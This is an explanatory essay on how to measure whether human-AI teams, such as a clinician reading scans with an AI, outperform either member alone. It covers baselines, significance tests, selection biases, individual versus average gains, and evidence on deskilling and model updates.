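
About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, and some saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. The explanations supported the AI's first choice, its top two choices, or its first choice with the second added only when the AI was unsure. One of the researchers wrote some of the explanations to test whether better ones would help more.

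On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, 5 points better than the AI. Adding an explanation of the AI's first choice did not change this significantly (88 percent). The other two tasks followed the same pattern. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's first choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, which suggests that a persuasive argument can sway people whether or not the answer is right.

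The pattern of errors is consistent with the gains coming from differences between the people and the AI. The beer reviews and LSAT questions included many items that the AI got right and people found difficult. The book reviews included fewer such items, and the AI's advice helped less on that task.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed the data and found that the gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every item the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. The teams achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain possible from always choosing the right member.

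They also treated the questions as a random sample to test whether the results would hold for new questions of the same kind. The teams' advantage over their better member held for both kinds of reviews but not for the LSAT, where the result was based on only 20 questions. So the original finding is sound for the reviews, but it is not evidence that people were catching the AI's mistakes.

### A fixed rule as a third baseline

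To find out what the interaction contributes, a hospital can add a third baseline to the human alone and the AI alone, namely a fixed rule that combines their separate answers. The team gain then splits into two parts:

team gain = [min{L(human), L(AI)} − L(rule)] + [L(rule) − L(team)]

The first bracket is the gain from combining different errors, and the second is what the interaction adds. The table shows how the same gain of 0.03 in the 1,000-scan test could come from very different sources. The team makes 90 errors in each row.

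| Rule's errors | Gain from combining answers | Gain from interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

In the last row, the team beats both of its members, but the clinician's discussion with the AI causes more errors than it prevents. The hospital would make 10 fewer errors if the clinician skipped the discussion, wrote down an answer and left the rest to the rule. The team's measured error rate is still 9 percent, so its gain is still evidence of how reliable its diagnoses are. But the hospital couldn't cite the gain as evidence that the clinician uses the AI well.

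Psychologists have already made this comparison with pairs of people. In *Does interaction matter?* (2014), Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues note that Koriat had obtained a gain from people who never met by always adopting the more confident person's answer. They tested that rule against 29 pairs of men who interacted. Each man looked at two brief displays, decided which contained a slightly brighter pattern, and rated his confidence. When the two disagreed, they saw each other's ratings and one of them decided for the pair. Some pairs discussed the decision first.

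The rule did as well as interacting when the partners were about equally good at the task, but interacting worked better when one partner was clearly better. The pairs had apparently learned whose confidence to trust, since they tended to side with the man whose confidence better predicted whether he was right. The rule treats everyone's confidence alike, so it can't do this, and it did worse than the better partner when the two were very unequal. Bang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether they had been right, but clinicians rarely get feedback that quickly.

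Real conversation with an AI may add more. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. Working alone, people were right 55.5 percent of the time. Working with the stronger model, GPT-4o, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the teams did better than GPT-4o alone, which was right 71 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B raised people's accuracy by 16 points, even though it scored only 39 percent alone.

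Some of the gain came from more than choosing between two answers. On questions that the person and the model would each probably get wrong alone, teams scored 4.6 points higher (plausible range 0.9 to 8.1) than a rule that used the answer of whichever was more likely to be right on each question. On the same questions, people who were especially good at working with an AI beat an estimate of how often at least one member would be right alone by 7 points, though the range is very wide (0.2 to 13.5). A person who asks a model to check a particular step can apparently get it to produce something that neither would have produced alone. However, these were test questions with fixed answers, and both models are now old.

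A clinician may also know things that no rule can take into account. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied two alternatives to showing a person the AI's advice: combining the two members' predictions, and delegating each case to one of them. They proved that standard methods of combining lose some of what the person knows, because the system receives only the person's final answer and not the probabilities behind it. Delegating avoids this loss but requires the system to identify which member is better in each case. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible if that expertise depends on information the system never receives, such as what a patient said during an examination. A clinician who sees the AI's reading can weigh it against that information, so we should expect interaction to be most useful in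 such cases.

The result depends on which rule the hospital chooses. A poor rule makes the interaction look better than it is, and the photograph experiment shows how much rules can differ. The hospital should choose a strong rule that uses the members' confidence as well as their answers, and tune it on scans that aren't in the test. Always following the AI is also a fixed rule, so if the hospital finds no better rule, it should use the better member as its baseline and credit the whole gain to the interaction.

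Some of that gain may still come from looking at the scans a second time. To check this, the hospital could ask clinicians to reconsider a sample of scans without showing them the AI's reading. If they correct nearly as many mistakes as they do with the AI, most of the improvement comes from the second look.

The third baseline requires little new data. Under the "answer, look, answer again" protocol, the hospital already has the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer for every scan. It only has to ask clinicians how confident they are in their first answer before showing them the AI's reading.

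## How large a gain must be, and how to measure it

The calculations so far have treated the hospital's error counts as exact. But a team gain of 0.03 on 1,000 scans could be partly luck, or real but too small to matter. Ferrario and colleagues require a gain to be non-trivial but don't say how large that is, and their definition of complementarity doesn't account for chance.

### How often teams beat their better member

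One way to judge a gain is by how unusual it is. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Their automated meta-analysis of October 2026 showed the same pattern. In it, AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and its papers hardly overlap with the earlier set.

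| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results comparing the team with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average effect | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Results comparing the team with its better member | 370 | 171 |
| Average effect | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Plausible range for that effect | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

To pool results as different as diagnoses and house prices, the researchers converted each to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores across participants, with a correction for small samples. Suppose clinicians who use an AI err on 9 percent of scans on average, and the better of the two errs on 12 percent when working alone. If individual error rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, g is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the same 3-point gain gives a g of 0.2. Researchers conventionally call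 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but we can't tell from g alone how many errors a team avoided.

Gains are less common than losses, but they are not rare, because results vary widely around the averages. In the 2024 data, chance accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation between results, and the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly 42 percent of them are gains. In a direct count of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44 percent) were positive.

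This limits what a regulator can conclude from the bare fact that a team showed a gain. By Bayes' theorem,

P(reliable | gain) = P(reliable) × P(gain | reliable) / P(gain)

The middle term can't exceed 1, so if 44 percent of all teams show a gain, learning that a particular team has one can multiply the probability that it is reliable by at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A regulator who thought that 30 percent of such teams were reliable could raise the probability for this team to at most 68 percent, and only if every reliable team showed a gain. A rarer result, such as an unusually large gain, could in principle raise it further.

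The chance of a gain also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 data, teams beat both members on average when the person was better (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. The hospital's AI made fewer errors than its clinician, so their team belongs to the second group. By the same bell-curve estimate, only about a third of the true effects in that group are gains.

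The type of task mattered too. Teams showed an average loss on tasks where people chose between options or gave a number (g = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text, the average was a gain (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Dividing the work between people and AI may help. Only four results in the 2024 data came from teams with a fixed division of labor. In one of those experiments, an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more accurate than a person, and left the rest to people. The team reached 84 percent accuracy, against 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But it compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the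 work may differ in other ways. It presents such patterns as hypotheses for future experiments.

There is little sign that teams are improving. In the 2024 data, the average effect rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in early 2023. The later average of −0.35 doesn't continue that rise, though it comes from studies of a different kind of AI.

The 2026 figure for the better member is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, from the 54 of 451 experiments that measured how the AI performed alone. The other experiments can show only augmentation, and those that measured the AI alone may be unusual in other ways. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, but it remains statistically significant.

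Automation could also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an AI from a different company checked another 30 at each. The second AI agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The checks were small, but an error large enough to reverse the result seems unlikely, especially since the 2024 study reached the same conclusion without automation.

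Results vary so much that neither average predicts well how one hospital's team will perform. The averages do give a regulator reason to doubt an unmeasured claim that a team beats both of its members. To find out whether its own team does, the hospital needs to measure it.

### Whether luck could explain the gain

The hospital's AI made 120 errors and its team made 90. Suppose the team fixed 50 of the AI's errors and added 20 new ones. On the other 930 scans, the team and the AI were either both right or both wrong, so those scans don't help to separate them. If the team were really no better than the AI, each of the remaining 70 scans would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. The standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

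z = (50 − 20)/√(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6

Researchers usually treat a z above about 2 as statistically significant. If you flipped 70 fair coins, you would get a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for this result.

With only 200 scans and the same error rates, the team would have fixed about 10 errors and added 4. The gain would still be 0.03, but z would be about 1.6. Fourteen fair coin flips split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18 percent of the time, so the hospital couldn't rule out luck.

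On 1,000 scans, the long-run gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.014 to 0.046. On 200 scans, the range is −0.006 to 0.066, so the AI may be slightly better than the team.

The test requires knowing how many errors the team fixed and how many it added, because how certain a given gain is depends on how often the team and the AI differ.

| Errors fixed | Errors added | Team gain on 1,000 scans | z |
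|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 0.03 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

A hospital that kept only the totals of 120 and 90 would have to treat them as coming from two separate batches of scans, which gives a z of about 2.2. Ferrario and colleagues' checklist includes the error rates and the gain but not these counts. They would be easy to add, since a hospital that has scored every answer already has them.

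Detecting a small gain takes many cases. If the team and the AI continue to differ on 7 percent of scans, the hospital needs about 600 scans for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03, and about 5,500 for a true gain of 0.01.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem. Besides showing people the model's suggestions, they tried sending each question to either the model or people, depending on how confident each was. The best version was right on 69.3 percent of 952 questions, against 68.9 percent for the model alone, a difference of about four questions. They estimated that their test had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. When there is no effect, a test at the usual threshold still detects one 5 percent of the time, so this test could hardly distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain, and its result is weak evidence either way.

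The team also has to pass the test against each member. At the hospital, the clinician's first answers are wrong on 150 scans. If the team fixed 80 of those errors and added 20, z is 6. The claim that the team beat both members is only as strong as the weaker of the two results, which is a z of 3.6.

Testing the team only against the member with fewer errors can mislead when the two members' error counts are close. Suppose the AI makes 120 errors, the clinician makes 122, and the team, which mostly follows the AI, makes 100. Compared with the AI, the team fixes 25 errors and adds 5, for a z of 3.7. Compared with the clinician, it fixes 102 and adds 80, for a z of 1.6. The team has clearly beaten the AI, but the clinician might be better than the AI in the long run and as good as the team.

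All of these figures describe one clinician. If ten clinicians read the same 100 scans, the hospital has 1,000 readings, but they are not independent. An unusually easy scan helps all ten clinicians, and an unusually careful clinician improves 100 readings. A test that treated the readings as independent would therefore overstate how certain the result is. To make a claim about its clinicians in general, the hospital needs enough clinicians as well as enough scans.

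Both meta-analyses treat people as the sample. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their weights reflect how much participants vary, not how many cases each participant saw. Some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 items and others on as many as 500.

### Two biases that work in opposite directions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends that engineers aim for complementarity and measure it "by gains over the better single source." That is the right comparison, but a hospital knows only which team member did better on the test, and luck probably raised that member's score a little.

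Suppose the clinician and the AI would each err on 12 percent of scans in the long run, with unrelated errors. On a test of 1,000 scans, one of them might make 113 errors and the other 126. The hospital will use the lower error rate as its benchmark, which averages about 11.4 percent over many such tests. A team with a true gain of 3 points will therefore appear to gain only about 2.4. On tests of 200 scans, the benchmark averages about 10.7 percent, and the apparent gain shrinks to 1.7 points.

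This bias is negligible when one member is clearly better. If the clinician's true error rate is 15 percent and the AI's is 12 percent, the bias is less than 0.02 percentage points on 1,000 scans. Reporting the team's advantage over each member separately avoids the bias.

The meta-analyses have the same bias, because they also compare each team with whichever member did better in the experiment. This bias is too small to explain their results. If an AI is exactly as good as the average person and 50 people work alone, the bias lowers g by about 0.06.

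Choosing the best of several protocols has the opposite effect. Suppose the hospital tries 20 protocols, none of which is really better than the AI, and each differs from the AI on 7 percent of scans. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the AI by about 1.6 points on 1,000 scans and by 3.5 points on 200 scans, which is more than the gain in the hospital's original test. There is also about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will pass the usual significance test. Protocols that resemble one another would produce a smaller bias, but a hospital can't easily tell how much smaller.

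Tuning a single protocol has the same effect, since each setting amounts to another protocol. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, for example, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) chose a confidence level below which people would take over from an AI. They picked the level that gave the highest accuracy on the same cases they used to report the gain. Xu and colleagues instead set their thresholds using 40 percent of their questions and reported results on the other 60 percent.

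A hospital can do the same by picking a protocol on some scans and measuring its gain on others. But if it splits 1,000 scans in half, it has only 500 for the final measurement, fewer than the 600 it needs for a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.03. The two biases won't reliably cancel out, because one depends on how close the members are and the other on how many options the hospital tried.

### Average gains and individual gains

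Even a large, well-measured average gain may not occur in any individual human-AI team. Suppose half of a hospital's clinicians make 80 errors per 1,000 scans alone, the other half make 180, and the AI makes 120. The weaker clinicians copy the AI, and the stronger ones ignore it. The teams then average 100 errors, compared with 130 for the clinicians alone and 120 for the AI, but no team makes fewer errors than its better member would alone.

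| | Alone | AI | With the AI | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger clinicians | 80 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Weaker clinicians | 180 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Average | 130 | 120 | 100 | 0 |

On average, the teams make 100 errors, the AI makes 120 and unaided clinicians make 130, so the hospital can report a gain of 0.02. Yet no clinician working with the AI makes fewer errors than the better of the two would make alone.

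Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this argument in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* to show that an average gain doesn't imply that any individual gained. The gain in the example comes from each clinician choosing well between working alone and deferring to the AI. This reduces the hospital's errors, but it gives a patient no reason to think that the clinician and the AI together catch mistakes that each would have made alone. The patient of a weaker clinician gets exactly what the AI would have provided.

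Baek and colleagues also ran an experiment that let them look for individual gains. In a classroom game, 69 people repeatedly decided how much of a product to order, using sales data from the clothing company H&M. Players earned money on each item they sold and paid to store what was left over. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever storing anything, which is better than anyone could realistically do. Each participant played up to three games with different products, and the researchers randomly assigned a different way of working to each game.

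| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering algorithm | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| A language model that sees the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| A person who sees advice from both, with the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| A language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

The researchers treated people who saw advice from both the algorithm and the model as the human-AI team. The team averaged 0.534, about 10 percent higher than the better member's 0.484. That 0.484 is slightly above the model's 0.482, apparently because the researchers identified the better member separately for each game. They estimate that luck would produce a gain this large about once in 10,000 tries.

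People seem to have made specific contributions. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on the way, and the model didn't always detect the error. People made up for this by ordering more than the model recommended. They also departed from its recommendations after sudden jumps in demand.

However, the "human alone" in this comparison had already seen the algorithm's advice. The researchers chose this benchmark because many companies already work that way and may want to know whether to add a language model. The algorithm performed worst of the five, so its advice may have misled some people, in which case unaided people would have scored above 0.466. It seems more likely that the advice helped and that unaided people would have done worse, but the experiment didn't test them. It shows only that people advised by both the algorithm and the language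 model beat people advised by the algorithm alone, and beat the language model when it had the algorithm's advice.

Finding individual gains is harder, because nobody played the same game both with and without the model. Baek and colleagues proved that one can still put a lower limit on how many people gained. Suppose 70 percent of people would score 0.5 or less if they relied on the better of their own decisions and the model's, but only 30 percent of people who work with the model score that low. Then at least 40 percent of people must rise from 0.5 or less to above 0.5 when they work with the model. The same reasoning works at every score, so the best lower limit comes from the score where the gap between the two percentages is largest.

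| Game | Average individual gain | Plausible range | Minimum share of people who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 | 60.5% |
| 2 | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 | 35.9% |

In the second game, the average person may have lost slightly even though some people gained. The model was strong in that game, and about 70 percent of the people who played without it scored no higher than the model did.

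Baek and colleagues call the minimum shares conservative, which is true of the theorem but not quite of the estimates. The estimates use the score with the largest gap, which is another case of choosing the best result on the test data. With 187 games spread over three products and three ways of working, each group had about 21 people. Even if two groups of that size came from the same population, their largest gap would average up to 17 percentage points. The researchers' plausible ranges all exclude zero, which is less reassuring than it sounds because a largest gap can never be negative. The 60.5 percent for the first game is far too high for luck to explain, but the other two figures are weaker evidence that anyone gained.

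A hospital that uses the "answer, look, answer again" protocol can calculate each clinician's gain directly, since it has both answers for every scan. (Baek and colleagues couldn't use this protocol because each order in their game affected later rounds.) But one clinician may read too few scans to distinguish a real gain from luck. A clinician who read 100 scans, fixed 5 of the AI's errors and added 2 new ones has a z of only 1.1. Among 50 such clinicians, several would show impressive gains by luck alone, so the hospital shouldn't single them out without testing them again.

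The distinction matters to a patient, who would rather know about their own clinician, but a regulator may need only the average.

### How large is large enough

Statistical significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the gain, so almost any real gain becomes significant with enough data. Suppose a screening program tests its team on 100,000 scans, and the team fixes 3,600 of the AI's errors and adds 3,400 of its own. The gain is 0.002 and z is 2.4, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Whether 2 fewer errors per 1,000 scans is worth having is a separate question. With only 200 scans, a gain of 0.03 would be well worth having, but the program could not be sure it was real.

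A hospital can answer both questions at once by choosing the smallest gain it cares about and testing whether the team's gain exceeds it. Ferrario and colleagues mention that the definition of complementarity could require a minimum improvement, though they don't adopt this requirement. In the 1,000-scan test, plausible gains range from 0.014 to 0.046, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the gain is more than 0.01, but not that it is more than 0.02.

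The size of a gain also depends on how the hospital counts errors. Suppose the AI's 120 errors are 60 missed tumors and 60 false alarms, and the team's 90 are 75 missed tumors and 15 false alarms. If every error counts the same, the team is ahead by 30. If a missed tumor counts five times as much as a false alarm, the AI's total is 360 and the team's is 390, so the team does worse. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the costs of different errors, and point out that a person who prevents rare disasters may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. They also note that improvements usually become harder to achieve as accuracy approaches 100 percent, so a gain of half a percentage point can be a considerable achievement for one team and trivial for another.

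A third party who wants to know whether the team is reliable can set the minimum gain less arbitrarily. If a regulator has decided on the highest error rate it will accept, the gain must be large enough to bring the team's error rate within that limit. The table assumes that the AI is the better member and that a long record has established its error rate of 12 percent.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Smallest gain needed | Whether the hospital's gain of 0.03 is enough |
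|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | Yes, and even a small loss would be acceptable |
| 10% | 0.02 | Probably, but 1,000 scans can't confirm it |
| 5% | 0.07 | No |

On this approach, how much a gain of a given size shows about reliability varies from case to case. Ferrario and colleagues require a gain to be practically meaningful. A gain that meets this requirement is a good reason to prefer the team to the AI, but as a condition on evidence of reliability, the requirement is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

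Ferrario and colleagues ask institutions to set and justify a threshold for when a gain is worth the effort. This makes sense for a hospital deciding how to use its own staff, but it is riskier when the institution also benefits from a favorable result. A vendor that wants to sell its product, or a hospital that has already bought it, has a reason to call a small gain meaningful. Patients suffer most of the harm from errors but rarely have a say in the threshold.

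Whoever sets the minimum gain should do so before seeing the results. Baek and colleagues registered their hypotheses before running their experiment, and a hospital could similarly record the protocol, the benchmark, the weight of each kind of error and the smallest acceptable gain. Otherwise, it could see a gain of 0.014 and then set the minimum at 0.01 to fit the result.

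## Whether the gain lasts

A hospital that finds a clear gain of 0.03 has learned how one clinician and one version of the AI performed over one period. Reliability is a tendency, so a patient who arrives two years later needs some reason to think the result still holds. Ferrario and colleagues require gains to be stable but don't say for how long, or how much variation is acceptable. They also note that researchers understand little about how software updates and human learning affect gains.

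A gain depends on the error rates of the clinician, the AI and the team, and each can change. Clinicians improve with practice or lose skills they no longer use, and vendors replace their models. The team's error rate can also change when neither member's does, for example if a clinician stops checking the AI after months in which it was nearly always right. A single test can't reveal these changes, however many scans it includes, because all its readings come from the same period.

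### Three waves of fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested people, an AI, and the two together, and later repeated the tests with more practiced people. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from realistic conversations, and high-quality human raters provided the ground truth.

The study's AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict served as a measure of confidence. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. In the first wave, 475 people recruited online checked sentences without the AI's help and were right 75.1 percent of the time.

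People did worse overall but better where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore routed those 280 sentences to people and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest. The gain from routing is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

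(280/1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 0.016

This raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's work. Accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. They were right on 73.3 percent of the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3 percent for the unaided group. People who saw both the verdict and the reasoning did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. The researchers then had 264 people check the sentences using the search results and quotations, which gave enough answers for a majority vote. Routing the 280 sentences to this group brought accuracy to 91.3 percent.

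The third wave used the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. The routing figures below use majority votes, and the other human figures are averages across individual raters.

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, all sentences | 75.1% | – | 82.7% |
| Unaided people, the 280 hard sentences | – | 67.3% | 74.1% |
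| Routing to unaided people | 89.3% | – | 90.3% |
| Routing to people with evidence | – | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Routing to people who saw everything, including the verdict | – | – | 88.9% |

In the third wave, routing still beat both members, but the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output did harm. On the hard sentences, people who saw the full output were right 70.0 percent of the time, 4 points less than unaided people. People who saw nearly the same display in the second wave had been right 69.8 percent of the time, so accuracy with the display had barely changed.

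Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target." The gain from routing lasted, but the best way to help the raters changed. A manager who relied on the second wave's results would have kept a display that the raters no longer needed.

The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same 1,918 sentences that produced the 89.3 percent, so that figure is probably a little too high. The human-AI team also beat the AI at other thresholds below 0.74, so the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The third wave is a partial check, since the researchers kept the threshold and collected new human answers but reused the sentences and the AI's verdicts.

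The evidence display may also have contributed less to the 91.3 percent than it seems. The 264 people could have taken part in earlier experiments, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped them. Practice may also explain the rise from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, but the researchers compared the pool at two times and did not follow individuals, so the weaker raters may have left.

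### How a stable gain can hide a worse team

The AI in that study stayed the same and the people improved. If the people get worse instead, the gain can be misleading. Heydari calls this a measurement trap and explains it with a simple identity:

change in gap = change in the team's score − change in the benchmark's score

The gap grows whenever the benchmark falls faster than the team does. Heydari's example uses scores where higher is better.

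| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 90 | 85 |
| Unaided human | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Team's lead over the human | 10 | 15 |
| Team's lead over the better member | 10 | 10 |

A manager who compares the team with unaided people would report that the AI has become more useful. A regulator who tracks the team gain would see no change. But if the scores are percentages of correct answers, the team now makes 15 errors per 100 cases instead of 10, so its process is less reliable even though its gain has the stability that Ferrario and colleagues require.

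Once the human fell below 75, the AI became the better member, which kept the gain from growing. Heydari describes the AI as putting a floor under the benchmark. With a weaker AI that scored 65, the later benchmark would be 70, and the team gain would rise from 10 to 15 points even though the team got worse.

The trap doesn't arise when the AI is the better member in both tests and its error rate hasn't changed. Suppose the hospital's clinician, working alone, used to make 150 errors per 1,000 scans and now makes 190, while the team's errors have risen from 90 to 105 and the AI still makes 120. The team's lead over the unaided clinician has grown from 60 errors to 85, but the team gain, measured against the AI, has halved from 0.03 to 0.015. Here the fall in the gain correctly indicates that the team has got worse, though the rise in the team's own error rate shows this too.

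### Whether people lose skill

It is still unclear how often unaided performance declines. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They assigned about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students, to one of three ways of practicing. One group had only their books and notes, a second could also use a standard chat interface to GPT-4, and a third used a tutoring version that had the solutions and gave hints instead of answers. After each practice period, all students took a closed-book exam without AI.

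Students without AI averaged 0.28 during practice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard chatbot raised this by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had practiced with the standard chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, while the tutor made no significant difference. The students who did worse did not realize they had learned less.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes something close to an AI-alone arm. The researchers sent the standard chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The chatbot was right 51 percent of the time. Students using it scored about 0.42, so they probably did better than they would have alone but worse than the chatbot. The comparison is rough because graders marked the students against a rubric,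 while the researchers counted the chatbot's answers as right or wrong.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after about 15 minutes. In their second experiment, 585 people solved three easy fraction problems, worked on 11 more either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then tried three without help. People who had used the AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone. The difference was larger in the first experiment, at 57 against 74 percent, but the rule for excluding weak participants may have inflated it, because people with the AI could pass by copying its answers.

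How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use it, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions. They didn't test it alone, but it would have made almost no errors, so a team had no room to do better than the AI alone.

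In both studies, the people without AI got more practice, so the results show that AI can keep people from learning, but not that it makes experts forget. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, suggests a similar effect over a longer period. According to FutureEd, an education policy organization, the study found that students' success on word problems in supervised exams fell to about 60 percent after ChatGPT's release, while their results on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, did not decline. The researchers couldn't confirm that the students were using AI.

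Evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In the three months before the centers introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the video, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

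The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed somewhat. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists this study as the only direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and calls it an early signal.

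Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
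|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI in their other colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the decline may reverse once doctors stop using the AI, but that wouldn't help a hospital that uses it every day.

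The two results may not conflict. The Norwegian data for experienced doctors are compatible with any result between a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent, and a fall to 23 percent would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden some loss.

| Study | Unaided performance | Was the AI tested alone? |
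|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Rose from 75.1% to 82.7% | Yes, on every sentence |
| Bastani and colleagues | 17% lower exam scores with the standard chatbot | Roughly, with different scoring |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 71% with earlier AI use, 77% without | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | No significant change | No |

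The colonoscopy studies couldn't have measured a team gain even with an AI-alone arm, because nobody knows how many growths the doctors missed. Of the five studies, only the one by Jain and colleagues shows what happened to a gain over time, and the people in it got better. The evidence of skill loss is a good reason to retest the one team member it concerns, but it doesn't show whether the team's answers got worse.

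### When the vendor replaces the model

Updating the AI to a more accurate model can make the team less accurate. Suppose an update corrects 40 of the 120 errors the hospital's AI used to make and introduces 20 new ones, so the AI now makes 100. The clinician was already catching 30 of the 40, so the update removes only 10 of the team's errors. The clinician has never seen the AI make the new kind of mistake and misses 16 of the 20. The team's errors therefore rise from 90 to 90 − 10 + 16 = 96, and the gain drops from 0.03 to 0.004.

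These figures are invented, and the study by Jain and colleagues can't test them because it used the same AI in all three waves. But the example shows why the vendor's own accuracy tests aren't enough. The team's performance depends on which errors the new version makes and whether the clinician recognizes them.

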